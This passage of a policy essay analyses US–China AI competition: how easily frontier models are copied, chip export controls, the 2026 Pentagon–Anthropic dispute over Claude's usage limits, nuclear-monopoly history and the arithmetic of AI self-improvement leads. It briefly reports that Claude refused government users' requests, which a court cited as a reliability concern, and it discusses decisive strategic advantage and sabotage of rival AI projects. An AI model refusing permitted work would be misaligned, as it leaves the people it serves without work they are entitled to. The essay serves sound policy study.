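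Gilli and Gilli give two main reasons why modern weapons are hard to copy. First, a modern weapon has so many interacting parts that small mistakes can ruin the whole system. Second, much of the knowledge needed to avoid those mistakes exists only in the experience of the teams that built the weapon, so a rival can't get it from stolen plans. The Soviet Union's struggle to copy IBM's computers fits this argument well.

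AI models do not fit it nearly as well. A frontier model is extremely complicated, but a training run produces its parameters automatically, and anyone who has the file can make a perfect copy. Followers can also test their work within hours, while an aircraft designer may wait years to find out that an engine fails. Experience still matters, as Grok 4's disappointing results suggest, and a lack of it may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest tasks. But this has kept Chinese developers only months behind, far less than the 12 years that separated the two fighters.

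The argument holds much better for chips. In a Tom's Hardware comparison, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do about 25 times as many low-precision calculations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model. Chipmaking depends on thousands of specialised machines and suppliers, and on years of practice at making them work together. Money and stolen designs can't quickly replace that practice.

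Weapons that use AI probably need more than a good model. A swarm of drones, for example, also needs reliable sensors, radio links that resist jamming, and crews who know what to do when something breaks. A rival that copied the leader's model within seven months might take years to build the rest. But the leader has to build those things too, and its rivals may well have an equally good model by the time it finishes.

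## How states direct private laboratories and restrict rivals

The US government owns none of the leading AI models, so it needs private companies to cooperate if it is to use an American lead for its own purposes. It can also lengthen that lead by keeping chips from rivals, which costs taxpayers much less than buying more chips for its own side. In 2026 the Pentagon used some of its strongest purchasing powers against Anthropic, and the outcome is the best evidence so far of how much control those powers give it.

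### From contracts to nationalisation

The table lists the government's main options from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What the state gets | What law it needs | Likely cost in talent and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use of a company's models | Ordinary purchasing law | Small |
| Conditions on use or reporting | Terms that every supplier must accept | Purchasing rules or a new act | Some companies may refuse to sell |
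| Priority order | First place in the queue | The Defense Production Act | Delays for other customers |
| Public-private partnership | A say in what companies build | Funding, and relief from competition law | Long negotiations and security vetting |
| Nationalisation | The models, the chips and the final decision on their use | An act of Congress, and compensation | Resignations and a difficult merger |

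In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their technology on secret networks. Such contracts let the military use a company's model, but the company still decides who else can buy it and what to train next.

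The Senate bill that Vincent describes would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' parameters, and to report a theft within 72 hours. These rules would help the government protect a lead from spies, but a company that disliked them could stop selling to the military.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI suppliers is part of this system. The act also lets the government lend money or promise purchases to expand production. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the executive order in 2025.

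Priority orders work best for goods that companies already sell, such as steel or chips. Under the act's regulations, a supplier can usually reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are terms of sale, and that a model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks would be a new product. The government might answer that national defence overrides both points, but it has not tested that argument in court.

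In a partnership, the government might provide sites, electricity and security while companies provide models and staff. Companies that pool chips or research risk breaking competition law, though the Defense Production Act offers them some protection if they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. Owning shares does not guarantee the government much influence. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but got no seat on its board.

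Secrecy would also slow a project down. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for the clearance that lets a company support top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about twice the time a project might gain by pooling the leading developers' computing power. Companies that already hold clearances could start sooner.

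Nationalisation would almost certainly need an act of Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. By September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly worth more than $900 billion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Buying the company would take 84% of the money in the Senate committee's defence bill, and its researchers could still resign.

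### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing it to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control, but Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

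In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

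Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

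Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while the US military was still using Claude.

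On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, justified the decision in a four-page memo that described the company as hostile. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies quickly stopped using Claude, but many were soon allowed to use it again. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Lin suspended the orders of 27 February and one of the two supply-chain risk designations. On 3 April the agency that buys technology for the civilian government restored Anthropic's products, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation,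 in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

By then some officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month. Amodei also discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials.

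### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The designation she reviewed relied on a law about sabotage by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon can buy AI from whichever company it likes.

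On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that this needs no bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

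Both rulings can stand because the two laws differ. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies can still buy it. The judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin pointed to Anthropic's public criticism, and the appeals court pointed to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

The Pentagon had meanwhile been moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline.

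People familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They also described Claude as part of Maven, the military's main system for organising intelligence, but Michael said all work on Maven had moved away from Claude months before. Claude may have remained in use elsewhere, or one of these accounts may be wrong. By either account, replacing it took at least six months.

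Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

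Anthropic has continued to sell to other parts of government. In early December it offered Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### When a government depends on a few sellers

The Pentagon's case rests partly on who should command the military. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company is free to decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. The case also rests on reliability, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit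 Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". The judges noted that Claude had refused government users' requests before.

Anthropic's defenders reply that a lawful use can still be unsafe and the developer knows best where its model fails. The military had also worked under the same two limits since 2024 without treating them as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that contractors would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being called a threat. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials argued the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards and could cause the government to lose access to advanced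 AI.

The Pentagon had good reason to drop Anthropic, whose terms it could not accept, but much less reason to try to cut the company off from every defence contractor, including for non-military work. Its fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation was also mistaken, because the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. But AI improves so quickly that the military will soon want a newer model, and owning a copy of the current one gives the government no control over how the company trains the next.

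The $200 million contract gave the Pentagon little bargaining power because it was small compared with Anthropic's other business. The wider ban was a serious threat, since Anthropic estimated that it would cost the company several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic still refused, and its reported value rose.

The Pentagon could switch because other American companies had models nearly as good. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake even without a dispute, since any supplier might fall behind. Merging the leading laboratories would give the combined project more computing power, but the government would lose the ability to take its business elsewhere, so it would need to own the project or control it very tightly.

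It is unclear how much freedom the Pentagon gained by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that appear similar to those it rejected from Anthropic. The wording may matter, though. When OpenAI announced its deal in February, Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater".

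New suppliers did not fix the Pentagon's own systems either. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not connect to other software or let users build AI agents.

So the US government only partly meets the condition on control. It can get frontier models for its own use and prevent any one company from dictating terms, but it cannot yet decide what the companies build or stop them from selling it to others.

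### Whether the government will take charge

Aschenbrenner thinks this arrangement cannot last. He argues that once officials understand that superintelligence could determine the military balance, they will refuse to leave it to a start-up, as they would with nuclear weapons. The dispute with Anthropic supports him in one respect, because as soon as AI became important in military operations, officials insisted that no company could limit how they used it.

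But US officials responded by buying from Anthropic's competitors. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't. Congress has also shown little interest in paying for government data centres. A government takeover of private laboratories therefore looks unlikely soon, unless a severe crisis changes many minds at once. Aschenbrenner expects such a crisis, so events so far cannot refute him.

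Chessen and Martell object that a takeover would be harmful because a secret military project would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public distrust AI. They compare this to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but which many people still associate with bombs.

They add that a Manhattan-style race would favour China, which is very good at building infrastructure and has been expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. This objection is weaker, because China would have the same advantage in a race against private American companies, which also need power stations.

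Supporters of an alliance want to share the project with other democracies. Aschenbrenner would model the alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. He would include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply. In 2024 Amodei proposed a looser coalition that would secure its chip supply, keep chips from adversaries and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining.

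An alliance makes sense because no single country can make advanced chips by itself. But it would probably be slower to make decisions, and secrets could leak from more places. Allies might also reasonably ask for guarantees. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 the American Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation with Britain.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

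Export controls can lengthen a lead because a follower's lag depends on how its resources compare with the leader's. By the earlier estimate, the cost of matching a leader falls about 14.7-fold for each year a follower is willing to wait. Halving what the follower's money can buy therefore adds this much to its lag:

12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(14.7) = 3.1 months

Doubling the leader's spending would have the same effect, but if the leader is a company that spends $200 billion a year, that would cost another $200 billion. Export controls cost the government little beyond enforcement. Chipmakers bear most of the cost through lost sales, which leaves them less money for research.

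The three months are a one-off gain. For the lead to keep growing, the follower's chips have to fall further behind each year.

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that controls slow Chinese developers. The tighter rental rules that reportedly delayed Z.ai's models followed a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Data centres elsewhere in Asia then had spare chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Since AI chips are scarce almost everywhere else, this is good evidence that Chinese developers had been important customers and could not easily get round the new rules.

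This evidence is still fairly weak, because one company's delays could have several causes. American developers were also making distillation harder at the time, so the effect of the controls is difficult to isolate. If controls and distillation limits together add about three months to the Chinese lag, as Tom's Hardware expects, that would be roughly the increase the formula predicts from halving Chinese resources.

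### Whether controls create their own competitor

Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run without Nvidia's. The switch will be painful because Nvidia's upcoming chip can move data to and from memory about five times as fast as Huawei's. But every developer that switches gives Huawei revenue and practice, much as American military orders gave Fairchild both in the 1960s. Chessen and Martell also expect China to partly make up the difference by using older chips in larger numbers.

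The most ambitious substitute is a Chinese EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, and people familiar with the project compared it to the Manhattan Project.

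China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls did not create this programme, though they probably made it more urgent. If the prototype leads to mass production around 2030, the controls will have slowed China for most of a decade and then lost much of their effect. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can accept that outcome, but the controls look riskier for a government that expects a longer contest, because it could end up facing a China that no longer needs American suppliers.

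### How Beijing directs companies it does not own

Most of China's leading AI developers are private, but the state can influence them in many ways. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and submit to security reviews. A 2017 law requires organisations to help with intelligence work. The state also buys "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that come with special influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took one in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a seat on its board.

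Chinese officials often direct companies through instructions rather than ownership. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips. Earlier that year the Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. A Chinese company that objected to such instructions could not expect a judge to strike them down, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic.

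This gives Beijing more control than Washington has, but officials can still order companies to do things that don't work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, the model was late, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. A year later, with Nvidia's chips harder to get, DeepSeek had a commercial reason to try Huawei again.

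## Whether a lead would be decisive, and how rivals would respond

If a technological lead gives a state power over its rivals, there should be evidence of it in American diplomacy from the 49 months when only the United States had atomic bombs.

### What the nuclear monopoly was worth

Few people at the time knew how small the American stockpile was. The US government later declassified the figures:

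| End of year | US atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, told President Truman that it had no assembled bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, a crew of 39 needed about two days to put one together, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

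American officers were not sure that atomic bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many as the United States had owned at the start of the year. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the Soviet army to lose its ability to overrun Western Europe.

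The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the United States. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the land and water routes to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain the next month. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones in Britain could not carry atomic weapons. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces could have shot down the transport planes but chose not to. Fear of the bomb may explain their restraint, but they may also have feared a long war with a much richer country.

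The United States also failed to reach agreements with the Soviet Union on these matters while it alone had the bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but came home without an agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international agency had taken control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

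Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ran out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking it outright. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to bring about peace, and the Truman administration disavowed the suggestion. NSC-68, a secret policy review, had already rejected preventive war that April. It argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that an attack would probably not make the Soviet leaders give in.

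Historians disagree about how much influence the bomb gave the United States. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American officials counted on it to win concessions in Eastern Europe. Whether or not they did, the Soviet Union kept control there. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look frightened. Marc Trachtenberg thinks the nuclear balance mattered a great deal, but much of his evidence comes from the years just after the monopoly. He finds that American leaders were cautious in 1950, when they felt weak, and more willing to take risks by 1953, when they had more than 1,000 bombs.

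Holloway's account fits the years of the monopoly best. The economist Thomas Schelling later distinguished between deterring a rival, which means persuading it not to act, and compelling it to do something against its will. American bombs probably helped deter an attack on Western Europe, but they compelled the Soviet Union to do almost nothing. Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that a large arsenal was worth more than a monopoly on a small one, and the United States built its large arsenal only after the monopoly ended.

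### How far ahead a few months could be

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the length of a lead matters only relative to the speed of progress. By that measure, a seven-month lead in AI could be decisive even though a 49-month lead was not enough in the 1940s. He compares the lag between competing projects, which he expects to be between a few months and a few years, with the time AI will take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that transition takes days, the first project will probably finish it before any other begins. If it takes decades, the followers will have time to copy the leader. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

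Suppose the leader automates its research and its progress becomes ten times faster. In seven months it makes 70 months of progress at the old pace, so a follower that was seven months behind is now nearly six years behind in ability. Aschenbrenner's argument about the Gulf War depends on this kind of multiplication, but turning seven months into the 20-year gap he has in mind would take a speed-up of more than thirtyfold.

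The follower will also automate its research. If it does so T months after the leader, and also becomes ten times faster, then the gap in ability, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is

gap = 7 + 9T

because the leader gains nine extra months of progress in every month that it alone has automated research. After that both progress at the same speed, so the gap stops growing.

| When the follower automates | Gap in ability, at the old pace | Lag the follower settles at |
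|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 months later | 2.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 7 months later | 5.8 years | 7 months |
| 12 months later | 9.6 years | 11.5 months |

The 7-month case is the natural one to expect, because the follower then reaches the ability the leader had when it automated. A follower that stole the leader's model or copied its methods could get there sooner. In the 7-month case, the follower is nearly six years behind in ability but will reach the leader's current level in seven months. A leader that wants to use its advantage to change the balance of power has to finish within that time.

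The lead grows further only if the leader keeps progressing faster than the follower, which could happen if the leader has more chips. If the follower automates after seven months but has so few chips that its progress is only five times faster than before, a year later it is almost 11 years behind in ability and 13 months behind in time. This is the best argument that a small lead could become decisive, and it depends more on the leader's advantage in chips than on having automated first.

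A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach, because the slowest part of research limits the whole. If writing code took half of all research time and AI made it eight times faster, research would become only 1.8 times faster. For research to become ten times faster, everything that AI does not speed up, including waiting for experiments to finish, would have to take less than a tenth of the original research time.

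### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies published a good deal of evidence in 2026 on how much AI increases their own staff's output. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since more code is not always better code. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

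Claude is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, the best one achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, compared with threefold a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results for about $18,000, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

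Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using 129 moments it had deliberately picked because a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step in 64% of them, but the poor human choices made that easier.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run AI agents. That shows how much researchers value the agents, but not how much the agents speed up research.

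Google DeepMind has made the most careful attempt to measure the effect, and its leaders disagree with one another about the result. Its October safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up in AI research as a whole. The details appear in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article:

- AI had written more than 75% of the laboratory's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's work.
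- The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.
- The laboratory's index of Gemini's ability, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April and 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant.

In the same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI" (Big Technology, *Far from RSI?*). In late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says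 AI models are now helping build better AI*).

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Pichai was talking about AI that needs no human help, while Brin and Kavukcuoglu were talking about AI that helps human researchers. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after Google had released three newer models, so the effect may have changed since the report. But he gave no figure for its size, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out. The report's figures are therefore better evidence than his remark, at least for the period up to September.

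If the whole increase in DeepMind's index is real and due to AI, progress became 30% faster. A seven-month lead would then equal nine months at the old pace, far short of six years. Researchers expect a much larger speedup soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Most of the researchers the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report expected recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months.

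### From a better model to a stronger military

Faster AI research would not make factories or armies ten times faster. A model might design a better missile in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to build it, test it, fix its faults and produce it in quantity. In 2025 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Seven months is about 5% of that. Some of the delay comes from bureaucracy that a frightened government could bypass, as Groves did, but his plants still took about two years to build.

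Hacking is the main exception, because a model that finds a flaw in a rival's software can exploit it almost at once. A lead of a few months therefore matters more in hacking than in any other military use. Anthropic reports that an early version of its Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software within weeks, faster than the software's maintainers could fix them. But the advantage can also disappear quickly, because once maintainers catch up, an attacker who was relying on those flaws has to find new ones.

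*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat its rivals in anything short of nuclear war, for example by destroying their power grids with a cyberattack. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might create such a monopoly by finding submarines in the open ocean, tracking mobile missile launchers or making missile defence reliable.

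The attacker would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05

or 5%, and on average three missiles survive. For a 90% chance that none survives, the attacker needs to succeed against each missile 99.97% of the time. A single flaw that disabled every missile at once, such as a weakness in the system that sends launch orders, would get round this arithmetic. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the attack against the real system, so its leaders would be staking their cities on a weapon nobody had tried.

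The rival would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, moving its missiles more often or ordering crews to launch on the first warning of an attack. These measures are cheap compared with superintelligence, which supports Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces. But launching on warning would make accidental war more likely, so a lead that failed to disarm a rival could still leave everyone less safe.

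Armed forces also have to learn how to use new technology. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but the Germans grouped theirs in fast-moving divisions, gave them radios and supported them from the air. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) with his theory of "adoption capacity". He argues that an innovation spreads more slowly if each unit is expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it, and that early adopters then keep their advantage for longer. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to reorganise. Britain built the first ones, but the American and Japanese navies used them most effectively, and most navies never tried to adopt them.

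AI gives a mixed result on Horowitz's two tests, cost and the need to reorganise. Cost will not keep rival armies from adopting AI for long, because open-weight models are cheap to run. The need to reorganise might, because an army that trusts AI to plan its operations needs different staff, different training and clear rules about who can overrule the AI. A country with the second-best model and a more adaptable army could easily gain more from AI than the country with the best model.

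Jeffrey Ding goes further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that a general-purpose technology gives the most power to the country that uses it most widely. His best example is the United States, which overtook Britain before the First World War. Germany led in some of the most advanced industries, such as chemicals, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers, who spread new machinery through the economy. Chips fit his theory too, since the American lead in computing reached the battlefield only after decades of civilian demand. His cases unfolded over many decades, but AI might spread much faster because AI agents can do some of the work of installing it.

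The American military has had trouble paying for software that would put existing models to use. In June 2026 President Trump ordered every part of the national security system to adopt AI faster. Three weeks later the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, most of it for defence. The request contained nothing specifically for the AI software these orders required, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Military commands usually buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts.

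Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, so his employer would profit from the extra money he recommends. A commander who is short of money may also be right to train pilots before buying software. But Lackey's account of how the money works is plausible and fits Horowitz's and Ding's theories well. The Pentagon asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure in the same year that some commands could hardly afford the software that would use it.

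### How rivals could respond

Other governments would probably respond to a declared state project long before it succeeded. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official who took that seriously would have good reason to keep the United States from winning.

A rival's simplest response would be to match the project. By the earlier estimate, a rival content to stay a year behind would have to spend only about 7% as much as the leader on training. China's government could also pool its companies' chips, probably more easily than Washington could, because its officials already direct those companies. Its shortage of advanced chips would limit what it gained from pooling. Still, an American project would show Chinese leaders how much the United States valued AI, much as the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to expand the Soviet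 atomic programme.

Another response is sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another seize a strategic monopoly. A threatened state would first hack its rival's AI project to ruin the training runs, and might eventually bomb the data centres. Because every state knows this, they argue, none dares to try for a monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the "mutual assured destruction" that discourages nuclear war, and say AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on how such conflicts escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

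History only partly supports the idea that states can and will stop a rival's weapons programme by attacking it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and a strong reason to stop the Soviet bomb, yet it never attacked the Soviet programme. In 1964 it considered bombing China's nuclear plants but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret weapons programme. Covert sabotage has a better record. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges without starting a war.

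The saboteur also has to know when to act. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came that August. A government trying to sabotage an AI project might likewise attack too late, or attack a project that was never close to succeeding. Bombing a data centre would also leave the researchers and any copies of the model elsewhere intact. The threat of sabotage would probably make a state project slower and more expensive, but it is much less reliable than the threat of nuclear retaliation.

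### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants what supporters of a race already believe: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. It derives three dangers from these premises.

A nuclear-armed rival would see a state project to win a decisive lead in AI as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The project could avoid this only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. In the first case, there would be no reason to race the rival. The second would require hiding such a large project, which is very difficult. In the third, the race would be close and nobody would have time for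 safety. A rival that can steal the project's results will keep up, but preventing theft gives it more reason to attack. Gathering everything at one secure site makes theft harder but gives an attacker a single target.

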